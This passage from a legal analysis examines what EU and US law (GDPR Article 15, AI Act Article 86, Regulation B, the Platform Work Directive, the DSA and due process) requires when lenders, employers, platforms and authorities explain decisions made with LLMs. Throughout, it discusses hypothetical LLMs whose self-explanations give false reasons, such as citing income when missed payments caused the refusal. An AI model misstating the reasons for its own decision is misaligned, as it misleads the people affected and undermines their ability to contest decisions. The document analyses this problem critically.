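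The word "actually" rules out a false account. The Court wrote that if the real profiling differed from what the company had told CK, the company must explain how the real result came about. It left the Viennese court to establish whether the two differed.

Under the general right of access, people can see the data held about them and check that the data are correct, but the Court did not entitle them to everything they would need to check the explanation itself, such as the expert's list of other people's scores. A false explanation breaches Article 15, but the person who receives it may have no way of knowing that it is false.

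CK had an obvious clue, because a very good rating does not fit with a refusal. The Brussels applicant has none.

The formula on the expert's list would not have been enough either, because the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. Complexity does not release the controller from the duty to explain. By analogy, a bank could not satisfy a request by sending the applicant pages of the model's chain of thought, or by replying that nobody understands how LLMs work.

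In paragraph 62, the Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept a simpler explanation as sufficiently transparent and intelligible, one that told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A bank can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, by rerunning the model with different data.

The Court wrote only that the national court "could" accept a counterfactual for profiling of this kind, so paragraph 62 does not make every counterfactual sufficient. The person must still be able to understand which of their data the controller used. An applicant given only a sentence about missed payments would not learn that the model also used their postcode.

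### When the controller claims a trade secret

Austrian law had supported the company's defence by generally excluding access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

If the controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the protected information to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court can limit disclosure, but under recital 63 of the GDPR, protecting secrets should not result in the person being refused all information.

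The procedure could be useful when an LLM makes the decision. A bank may treat its prompts and lending rules as secret, and the model's supplier may keep the model's internal workings secret. An authority can require all the information it needs for its work, and its staff are bound to secrecy. If it also obtained access to the system, it could rerun the applicant's file, which the applicant cannot do. However, the judgment does not order such a test.

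### The Brussels letter under *Dun & Bradstreet*

CK's case concerned a credit score, not an LLM, so applying the judgment to the Brussels letter is an inference. An LLM, unlike a conventional score, has no fixed rule that its owner can look up, so the principles it "actually applied" are open to dispute.

The principles in the bank's instructions were "actually applied" only if the model followed them. The bank might argue that describing the instructions is enough, because it gave the model the file and its lending policy and told it to apply the policy. A person at the bank could describe all this accurately without asking the model anything. But suppose the policy tells the model to ignore missed payments that the customer has since paid, and the model refuses the loan because of them anyway. A description of the policy would then mislead the applicant about the decision.

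The judgment also gives the bank's argument little support. The Court of Justice required an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism, and told the company to explain how the "actual" profiling had led to that result. The more natural reading is therefore that the bank must tell the applicant about the missed payments.

| Requirement | The Brussels letter | Could a self-explanation meet it without outside evidence? |
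|---|---|---|
| Concise and intelligible form | Meets it, leaving aside the choice of language | Yes |
| Which personal data the bank used | Mentions only income | Partly. The model can list what is in the file, but the bank's own records are more reliable |
| Procedure and principles actually applied | Gives a false reason | No. The text may be true, but the bank cannot tell without testing it |
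| Reasons that the person can use to contest the decision | Leads the applicant to argue about income | No. A false reason leads to the wrong challenge |
| A counterfactual, if the bank chooses to give one | Implies that a higher income would help, which the rerun disproved | No. Someone has to run the model on the changed file |
| Significance and likely consequences | Leaves them out | Yes, if the bank supplies the facts, such as when the applicant may reapply |

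Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so even a true self-explanation would not be enough by itself. The evidence from the bank's reruns shows that the Brussels letter fails the central requirement.

When the bank reran the decision, it removed all three missed payments at once, so it knows that a file with none would be approved, but not whether a file with one or two would be. Paragraph 62 refers to the extent to which a change in the data would have altered the result, so a careful bank would test those files too.

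The bank could then write something like this: "Our system used your income, your existing debts and your payment history. It refused the loan because our records show three missed payments. It would have approved the loan if you had missed no payments and everything else had been the same." The applicant could check whether they had missed those payments and, if not, contest the refusal on that ground. An LLM could draft this explanation if the bank gave it the test results and checked the draft against them.

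### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is negotiating changes to some of these provisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft from talks between member states, reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22.

Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission proposes instead to permit such decisions on those same three grounds. It would also make the contract ground easier to use by letting an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human, such as a credit officer, could have made it.

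The Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 would probably not reduce what an explanation has to contain. It would replace only the first two paragraphs, leaving the safeguards in paragraph 3 in place. Article 15(1)(h) would still apply to automated decisions under Article 22(1). The Commission also proposed to exempt some controllers, such as a craftsman with a few clients, from giving notices under Article 13, but not controllers that make such automated decisions.

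The Commission's proposed change to Article 12(5) could affect applicants more directly. Controllers can already refuse, or charge for, requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The change would extend this to requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might try to use the new ground to deny an explanation to an applicant who wants it to contest a refusal. That would be hard to reconcile with *Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the Court of Justice described contesting the decision as a main purpose of the right to an explanation.

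The February draft departed from the Commission's position on both points. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, the draft deleted the rewrite of Article 22 and let controllers refuse a request as abusive only if they could demonstrate abusive intent. The next draft contained new wording for Article 22, but *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a German lobbying letter from April, criticized this wording as practically the same as the current law.

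The member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, which the Council circulated as document 14756/26 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents, but does not mention Article 22. The earlier drafts suggest that member states want to leave that article much as it is, but they do not establish what the mandate provides on Articles 12, 15 or 22.

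The agreed text also strengthens protection for trade secrets. This probably does not undermine the ruling in CK's case, because the dispute described in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026) concerned the Data Act, a separate law on sharing data from connected products, rather than access under the GDPR.

Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments and that the political camps were still far apart in early October. Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. EU leaders had called for a deal before the end of 2026. Until a new law takes effect, banks must answer access requests under the current articles,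 as the Court interpreted them in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

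## What does the EU AI Act add?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, fills part of the gap that the GDPR may leave when a credit officer really assesses each file. The right to an explanation in its Article 86 covers decisions that a person made with the help of certain AI systems. The European Commission's proposal did not include this right. The European Parliament added it and the final negotiations narrowed it, according to *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry.

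### Who can ask, and whom

The wording, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, sets four conditions:

- Annex III of the Act lists the AI system as high-risk.
- The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, took a decision on the basis of its output.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
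- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or help decide who gets public benefits. It also covers uses in employment, education, policing, migration and the courts. Article 86 excludes point 2 of the annex, which concerns safety components of infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. A listed system is not high-risk if, for instance, it only improves work a human has already completed, unless it profiles people. An LLM that only words a refusal would therefore rarely trigger Article 86. If a scorecard made the decision, Article 86 applies only if the scorecard is itself a high-risk AI system.

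Lawyers disagree about how much a system must have influenced a decision for Article 86 to apply. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, and some commentators conclude that the article excludes decisions that a system only partly prepared. Hospes and colleagues reply that the article does not contain the word "mainly" and that a recital cannot override an article. They argue that the output must have had a real influence on the result, not just a subordinate role. This is the better reading of the binding text, though no court has confirmed it.

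The person's own view matters in judging harm, but commentators dispute whether a purely financial loss is enough. They also dispute whether companies can use the right, since Article 86 refers only to "persons". Even if companies can use it, the right would be of little help to a small firm after a bank refuses it a loan, because Annex III's creditworthiness entry covers only natural persons.

The request goes to the deployer, not to the company that developed the system. This rule is harder to apply when one company produces a score and another acts on it, as in CK's case. Hospes and colleagues think the credit bureau would probably have to answer, because it is the one using the AI system.

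### Overlap with the GDPR and other laws

| | Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions, as the Court of Justice interprets them | Decisions based on a listed system's output, including decisions by a person |
| Data | Personal data only | Any data |
| Who must answer | The controller | The deployer |
| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
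| Deadline | One month, or up to three for complex requests | None stated |

A benefits agency might use an algorithm to select claimants for a fraud check but leave the decision to its investigators. Hospes and colleagues use a case like this to show where Article 86 of the AI Act can apply and Article 22 of the GDPR may not. They recommend borrowing the GDPR's rules on deadlines, form and cost, because the AI Act has none for requests for explanations.

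Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions in EU or national law, and under Article 86(3) the article applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the same right. Hospes and colleagues conclude that the Article 86 right can exist alongside the GDPR's, because the two have different conditions and content. The drafting history supports the opposite view, since Parliament's version stated that the right applied regardless of the GDPR's provisions, and the negotiators replaced that sentence with paragraph 3. The report nevertheless advises deployers in doubt to assume that Article 86 applies.

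Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives borrowers an explanation of the assessment. But the words "to the extent" suggest that another right displaces Article 86 only where the two overlap. The directive requires the lender to explain how automated processing affected the decision, but does not expressly require it to explain how the work was divided between the system and the credit officer, so a borrower could still try to claim that explanation under Article 86.

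### The role and the main elements

An explanation of the system's role covers which parts of the work the system did and which parts people did. Hospes and colleagues would have the deployer state when and why it used the system, how far the output determined the result, and how much freedom a human had to change that result. The deployer should also describe how the human used that freedom in the particular case. Stating that a member of staff reviewed the recommendation would not be enough if the review lasted ten seconds and nobody opened the file.

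The Act does not define the "main elements of the decision taken". Hospes and colleagues take them to include the reasons for the decision, the data behind it and how strongly each factor counted. They also recommend explaining the decision's effects on the person. They don't think a deployer has to hand over the whole algorithm, and they suggest holding explanations to a higher standard when the likely harm is more serious.

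Hospes and colleagues' inclusion of the data and the weights is open to challenge. Parliament's draft entitled people to the "main parameters" of the decision and "the related input data", but neither phrase appears in the final text. Hospes and colleagues regard "elements" as broader than "parameters", and argue that nobody can contest a decision without knowing which data it used. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whose comments they discuss, does not think that Article 86 generally requires deployers to identify the most influential inputs, but he accepts that they must when those inputs are among the main elements of the decision.

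### Can the deployer send the model's own text?

Suppose a company has an LLM read job applications and recommend whom to reject, with reasons. The model writes that an applicant lacks warehouse experience. A recruiter agrees and rejects the applicant, who then asks for an explanation. Could the company answer by forwarding the model's text?

The best argument that an LLM's explanation could satisfy Article 86 relies on the words "the decision taken". If a recruiter checked an applicant's CV and rejected them for lack of experience, then lack of experience was a main element of the recruiter's decision, whatever happened inside the model. Article 86 does not expressly require an account of the model's internal workings, and the removal of "parameters" from the draft suggests that the negotiators did not want a technical one. Even Hospes and colleagues accept that a deployer need not explain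 every parameter, and that too much detail can make an explanation harder to understand. A short, fluent paragraph by an LLM would avoid that problem.

Górski's work partly supports this argument. Górski distinguishes how a system reached a result from the legal and factual grounds that justify the result, and argues that a consumer cannot learn from a list of technical weights whether a refusal was justified. But the broad right Górski proposes requires both a technical explanation and a legal justification, so the company would still have to explain what the system did.

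The company must also describe the system's role truthfully, and the model's text is poor evidence of that role. Only the company's own records can show how long the recruiter spent on the file and how often recruiters overrule the model. The text may also misstate why the model recommended rejection. If the reason was a two-year gap in the CV but the text cited a lack of experience, a company that repeated the text would give the applicant a false description of the system's role.

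Article 86 also weakens the argument based on the recruiter's decision, because it covers only decisions based on the system's output. If the recruiter judged the file independently, the recruiter's reasons may fully explain the decision, but it is doubtful that Article 86 applies. If the recruiter relied on the model, Article 86 clearly applies, but the factors behind the model's output were then probably a main element of the decision. An untested self-explanation is therefore weakest in the cases that Article 86 most clearly covers.

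Recital 171 also counts against it. Under the recital, an explanation should be "clear and meaningful" and give people a basis for exercising their rights. If the gap in the CV was parental leave, the applicant might have a discrimination claim, but a letter about warehouse experience would not alert them to it.

In the pending case C-245/25, whose questions EU Law Radar reproduces, a national court asks the Court of Justice whether the right to an explanation is satisfied if an expert has verified the AI's result using their professional skills and experience. If so, the company might only have to reply that a qualified recruiter had checked the recommendation. The applicant would then learn something about the system's role but not why they were unsuccessful.

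### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

A deployer can also use a method that probes the model from outside. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten common methods of this kind. A legal expert among them first translated Article 86 into technical properties. On this reading, an explanation must name all the factors that influenced the output and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. It need not describe the model exhaustively. Resistance to deliberate manipulation carries half weight.

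The researchers gave each method a rating from 1 to 5 on each property, which they converted to a scale with a maximum of 1. The overall score for Article 86 is a simple average:

score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

The table shows five of the ten methods. The overall scores for DiCE and LIME, and some component scores, are calculated from the researchers' ratings and formula.

| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score |
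|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | How far each input moved the output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule that fits the case | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules selected with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple model that imitates the system near one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

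DiCE scores lower because it can produce different counterfactuals for the same case on different runs. This matters for a bank that wants to rely on the Court's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet* that a counterfactual might be enough.

These scores are informed opinions, not measurements. The researchers based them on published work about each method, revising drafts by ChatGPT. They say the scores are meaningful only for comparing these methods and do not prove legal compliance. The rankings did not change when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2.

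SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness also assumes exact calculation, which requires the model's output for every possible combination of inputs. A loan file with 21 items has 2<sup>21</sup>, or about 2.1 million, combinations. A bank using an LLM would have to use an approximation, which Sovrano and colleagues warn can be less faithful.

They did not rate explanations written by LLMs. However, they read Article 86 as requiring explanations to be faithful to the system, although the article does not use the word "faithfulness". This reading weakens the argument for forwarding the model's text.

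### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 provide

Some of the material for an explanation must come from the provider, the company that develops the system or places it on the market. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and to supply instructions for use. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them and, where necessary, override them. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

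The recruiter's employer could use the instructions to describe the system's purpose and known limits. Its oversight arrangements would show who could have overruled the recommendation, and the logs might show what happened to this application. None of this necessarily reveals why the model recommended rejection, so the employer would still have to test for the reason.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to give information to deployers. Hospes and colleagues point out that neither Article 13 nor Article 14 obliges a deployer to explain a decision to the person concerned. People sometimes cite Article 13 as if it gave affected persons an explanation. The confusion is understandable, because Parliament's draft of the right to an explanation referred to Article 13, and Article 13 of the GDPR does require organisations to inform individuals.

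Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It also requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. Under Recital 93, deployers should also mention the right to an explanation, and Hospes and colleagues recommend doing so in the decision letter at the latest. The notice matters because the deployer has to explain only if someone asks, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know that an AI system was involved has no reason to ask.

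### Has Article 86 applied since August 2026?

The AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed part of the Act shortly before its general application date of 2 August 2026. For Annex III systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX (Hospes and colleagues mistakenly place it in Chapter III at one point). The Omnibus did not amend Article 86 or give it a separate date, so under Article 113 it has applied since 2 August 2026.

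It is less certain whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. One obstacle is that the Omnibus postponed Section 1, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A deployer could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. They could add that lawmakers postponed the other rules because standards and authorities were not ready, which does not justify delaying an explanation.

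Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems placed on the market before Chapter III takes effect only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date. Operators include deployers, and every system in use today entered the market before December 2027. Read literally, the provision would therefore shield private deployers from Article 86 now and for as long as they keep the old design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Applicants could cite Recital 39 of the Omnibus in response, because it explains this grace period mainly as a way to let existing products be sold without new requirements or certification. A court might therefore limit the grace period to product rules, but the words "this Regulation shall apply" are broader than that.

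Commentators have done little to settle when Article 86 starts to apply. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers written before the Omnibus, gives the date as 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Omnibus, confirms the general date and the postponement but does not discuss Article 86.

Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, wrote in May that neither of two references to the Court of Justice, C-245/25 and C-806/24, could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet". C-806/24 arose when a Bulgarian phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). The customer argued that Article 86 covered the automatic calculation of the fees. The Court rejected a later reference between the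 same parties as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had supplied too little information (CJEU, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

If Article 86 already binds deployers, they may owe explanations more than a year before their suppliers must provide the instructions that would help them give those explanations. Applicants would have a right to ask for an explanation, but until December 2027 Article 26 would not require anyone to tell them that an AI system had contributed to the decision.

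## What must people be told when credit, work, an online account or a public benefit is refused?

Under the GDPR and the AI Act, people usually have to ask before anyone owes them an explanation of an individual decision. But many rules for specific fields require the lender, platform or agency to give reasons with the decision or soon after, even if nobody asks. These rules vary in how much detail they require, and some don't clearly require the actual reasons for the decision. Some are decades older than LLMs.

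### Credit in the United States

American lending law has the most explicit rule on accuracy. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the notice requirements in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. This letter, known as an adverse action notice, must either give specific reasons or state that the applicant can request them within 60 days. If the applicant does, the lender has 30 days to reply.

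A lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It can't just write that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The rule also protects businesses, which the AI Act's entry on creditworthiness leaves out, but a business with revenue above $1 million has to request the reasons in writing.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant may not see its relevance, such as the age of their car. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

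The commentary requires accuracy but not much detail. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. If one item in the applicant's record, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that item.

The Brussels letter would fail this test. The model may well have considered the applicant's income, but the letter leaves out the missed payments, which were a principal reason. A notice that said only "delinquent credit obligations", one of the commentary's example reasons, would have served the applicant better than a fluent paragraph about income. Regulation B requires the lender to identify the right factors, not to provide the readable detail that an LLM easily produces. The lender can't rely on an untested self-explanation to identify those factors.

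### How a lender finds the principal reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. In either case, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

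In this invented example, the pass mark is 150 and the applicant scored 105:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Income | 40 | 50 | 10 | 75 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 47 | 12 | 45 | 10 |

This person fell furthest short on payment history when compared with applicants who just passed, but on income when compared with all applicants. Either method of comparison complies, so even a lender that knows its scorecard completely has some choice about which reason comes first. But switching between methods to find the least embarrassing reason would be hard to defend.

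Regulation B was not written with LLMs in mind, and an LLM assigns no points to the items in a file. The regulation treats a system as "judgmental" unless it is a scoring system derived from data on applicants and validated statistically, so an LLM that reads a file and a lending policy would probably count as judgmental. For judgmental systems, the commentary requires reasons that relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but there is no such person if the model decides alone.

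The duties to be accurate and to give the principal reasons apply to every kind of system, so a lender cannot cite just any item in the file on the grounds that the model reviewed all of it. The sensible approach is to adapt the scorecard method by replacing one item at a time with a typical value for applicants who narrowly succeed, running the model several times for each replacement, and recording how much less often it refuses. The lender could then check whether the model's own explanations name the items whose replacement reduces refusals most.

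The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgment. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a credit officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score falls in a band between passing and failing and the officer refuses after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. By analogy, if an LLM recommended approval and the officer refused, the lender could not send the applicant the LLM's text as the explanation. If the LLM's recommendation and the officer's judgment both contributed to the refusal, the text could explain only the LLM's part, and only if it was accurate.

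### What remains of the CFPB's guidance on AI

In July 2020, well before lenders began using LLMs, the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight* discussed how complex models could meet the notice requirement. Regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) reported that the bureau wanted to explore how accurate explanation methods were, especially for deep learning, and had noted that its two example methods dated from 1982 and might not suit current models.

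The bureau later took a firmer position in two circulars. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not rely on complex algorithms for credit decisions if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the reasons listed there were not accurate or specific. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* reported that overly broad or vague reasons would not comply.

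The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders can no longer treat them as the regulator's current position, and federal enforcement may now be less likely. The withdrawal did not change section 1002.9 or the commentary, which require accuracy.

A later revision of Regulation B, in force since 21 July 2026, did not target the notice duty either. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists changes to the rules on indirect discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

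The main point of the second circular also survives in binding rules. Appendix C of the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warns that a lender does not satisfy the notice requirement by ticking a reason on a form if it did not actually use that reason. A lender that told an LLM to pick the closest reason from a standard list would have the same problem.

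### Credit in the European Union

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, gives borrowers more information about the automated process but less assurance that a refusal will come with reasons. Its rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. A directive does not by itself bind private lenders, so borrowers must rely on the national law that implements it. The directive covers credit such as the Brussels loan of 5,000 euros.

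Article 18(9) requires a lender that rejects an application to tell the consumer without delay. Where relevant, the lender must also tell the consumer that it used automated processing to assess creditworthiness, that they have a right to a human assessment, and that they can contest the decision by a procedure the lender must explain. The lender does not have to give its reasons in this first letter. If the refusal resulted from a credit database check, a separate provision requires the lender to tell the consumer about the result and the database.

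The consumer can then request an explanation under Article 18(8). The explanation must be "clear and comprehensible" and cover the creditworthiness assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. A recital adds that it should include the main variables. Unlike Regulation B, the article does not expressly require the lender to describe the factors "actually considered". But a lender that names the wrong factor cannot correctly explain how automated processing affected the decision.

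The word "risks" goes beyond the GDPR's wording. For an LLM, it could reasonably include the risk that a rerun would give a different result. The lender would then have to measure that risk and add it to any explanation the model gives of its own decision.

The explanation is part of the right to human intervention, so an automatic reply containing only the model's text seems insufficient, even if the text is true. A staff member could use an LLM to draft the reply, but would need enough information to answer questions about the assessment and to carry out a review if the consumer asks for one.

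### Work

The EU's strongest duty to explain decisions at work applies to digital labour platforms, such as companies that assign deliveries or taxi rides through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the Platform Work Directive, 2024/2831. Its Article 11 covers people who work through these platforms, whether or not they are employees, but excludes those who are also business users under a separate EU regulation.

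A platform must explain any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, if the worker wants an explanation. It must also provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the "facts, circumstances and reasons leading to the decision".

The platform must give the worker a written statement of reasons, even without a request, for the most serious decisions: restricting, suspending or closing the worker's account, refusing to pay for work, or any decision with similar effects. The statement must arrive without undue delay and no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a sufficiently precise and properly substantiated reply.

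Suppose a courier's account shows several sudden jumps in location, and an LLM recommends suspending the account partly because of them. A manager agrees, and the LLM writes to the courier that the reason was repeated late deliveries. Article 10 requires a human to decide whether to suspend an account, but if the manager accepted the recommendation without looking further, the location jumps still contributed to the suspension. The courier might have an innocent explanation for them, such as a faulty phone, but would have no reason to offer it in reply to a letter about late deliveries.

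To correct the letter, the contact person would need the location records, the recommendation and evidence of what the manager considered. An LLM could summarise this material, but only after someone had preserved it and tested whether the location data had changed the recommendation. Asking the model to elaborate on the letter would not be enough, because it might only add detail about late deliveries.

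The directive does not cover the rejected warehouse applicant in the previous section, because applying for a conventional job is not platform work. The applicant has to rely on the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act.

US federal law also imposes no general duty to tell job applicants why they were rejected. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require employers to notify applicants they reject because of a report from a consumer reporting agency. The CFPB's circular 2024-06 addressed background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, but the bureau withdrew it on the same day as its circulars on credit.

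### Online accounts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, such as social networks and online marketplaces, to explain restrictions on their users. Article 17 applies when a service removes content, makes it less visible, stops payments, or suspends or closes an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. It does not cover a refusal to open an account, or an account closure for an unrelated reason such as an unpaid bill.

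The service must send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" by the time the restriction takes effect, provided it has the user's electronic contact details. The statement must describe:

- the restriction, including its duration and territory where relevant
- the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision"
- any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision
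- the law or contractual term that the service applied, and why the content breaches it
- the user's options for challenging the decision

Article 17(4) requires this information to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances. The information must also reasonably allow the user to effectively use the options for challenging the decision.

An LLM can explain fairly well why a post containing a threat violates a ban on threats, and a reader can check the explanation against the post and the rule. But the facts that the service relied on have to come from the record of the decision. If an LLM removed a post because it mistook a link for a scam, a persuasive explanation about an insulting word elsewhere in the post would describe a possible violation but misstate the reason for the removal.

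Rerunning the model without the insulting word could expose the error, but the service would also need records of any user complaint that started the review and of any human decision, because the model cannot reliably supply those facts from the post alone.

In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the social network X had breached Article 17 by not properly explaining to a user, Danny Mekić, why it had made his account less visible. The case shows that a user can obtain a ruling on an inadequate statement of reasons, though it did not concern an LLM's self-explanation.

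All but the smallest online platforms must also send their statements of reasons, without users' personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use the database to look for repeated or vague wording. To check whether a statement gives the real reason, they would also need the content and access to the system that judged it.

### Public authorities in Europe

Public bodies had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used algorithms. Article 41(2)(c) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights states this duty in very general terms, as "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". The article is addressed to the EU's own institutions and agencies, but the Court of Justice applies a similar duty to national authorities when they implement EU law, as a general principle of good administration.

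In *Commission v Sytraval and Brink's France* (1998), the Court held that a statement of reasons must disclose the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the affected person can understand the reasons and a court can review them. The institution need not discuss every relevant fact and point of law.

The judgment refers to the reasoning an institution "followed", which counts against a reason invented by an LLM. But in the same judgment, the court distinguishes a missing or inadequate statement of reasons from a statement whose reasons are wrong. A court might therefore find that a clear but false letter meets the formal duty, then annul the decision because the stated reason doesn't support it. It is harder to say how a court would treat a letter whose reason is lawful and fits the facts but played no part in the decision.

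French law is more specific about algorithms. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld a law that let authorities make some individual decisions solely by algorithm. It did so partly because of several safeguards. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the main features of how it worked. The authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm whose operating principles it can't disclose because they are secret.

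The Council also required the authority to understand and control the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it was applied to the person. It concluded that an authority may not base an individual administrative decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules, unless the authority controls and validates those revisions.

This does not ban every system that learned from data. An LLM whose internal values stay fixed after training does not change its rules with each benefit claim. A supplier's update could still change how the model treats the next claim, and an authority that installed the update without checking it would struggle to show that it controls the system. Even with a fixed model, the authority has to explain how the model treated the particular claim, and a self-explanation does not enable the authority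 to do that.

French administrative law lets people request an explanation of an individual decision that used an algorithm. The authority must tell them, in intelligible form, how and how much the algorithm contributed, the data used and their sources, the parameters and any weights applied to the person's situation, and the operations the system carried out. An authority that uses a conventional benefit formula can provide all of this. An LLM can write a paragraph on each item, but it has no simple list of weights for the authority to copy, and an invented list would not comply.

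### Public benefits in the United States

In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how the government can take away benefits that someone is entitled to. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York residents whose welfare payments the authorities had stopped or were about to stop. The Supreme Court required timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons for a proposed termination, and a hearing before the payments ended, so that recipients could challenge mistaken facts and misapplied rules.

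The government can stop some benefits before holding a full hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed this for disability benefits after weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, the likely value of additional safeguards, and the government's interest, including its costs. A false reason in the notice would make the remaining safeguards less useful.

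Individual benefit programmes add their own requirements. Under federal rules, a notice from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme mainly for people with low incomes, must contain "a clear statement of the specific reasons supporting the intended action". It must also identify the regulations behind the action and explain how to request a hearing.

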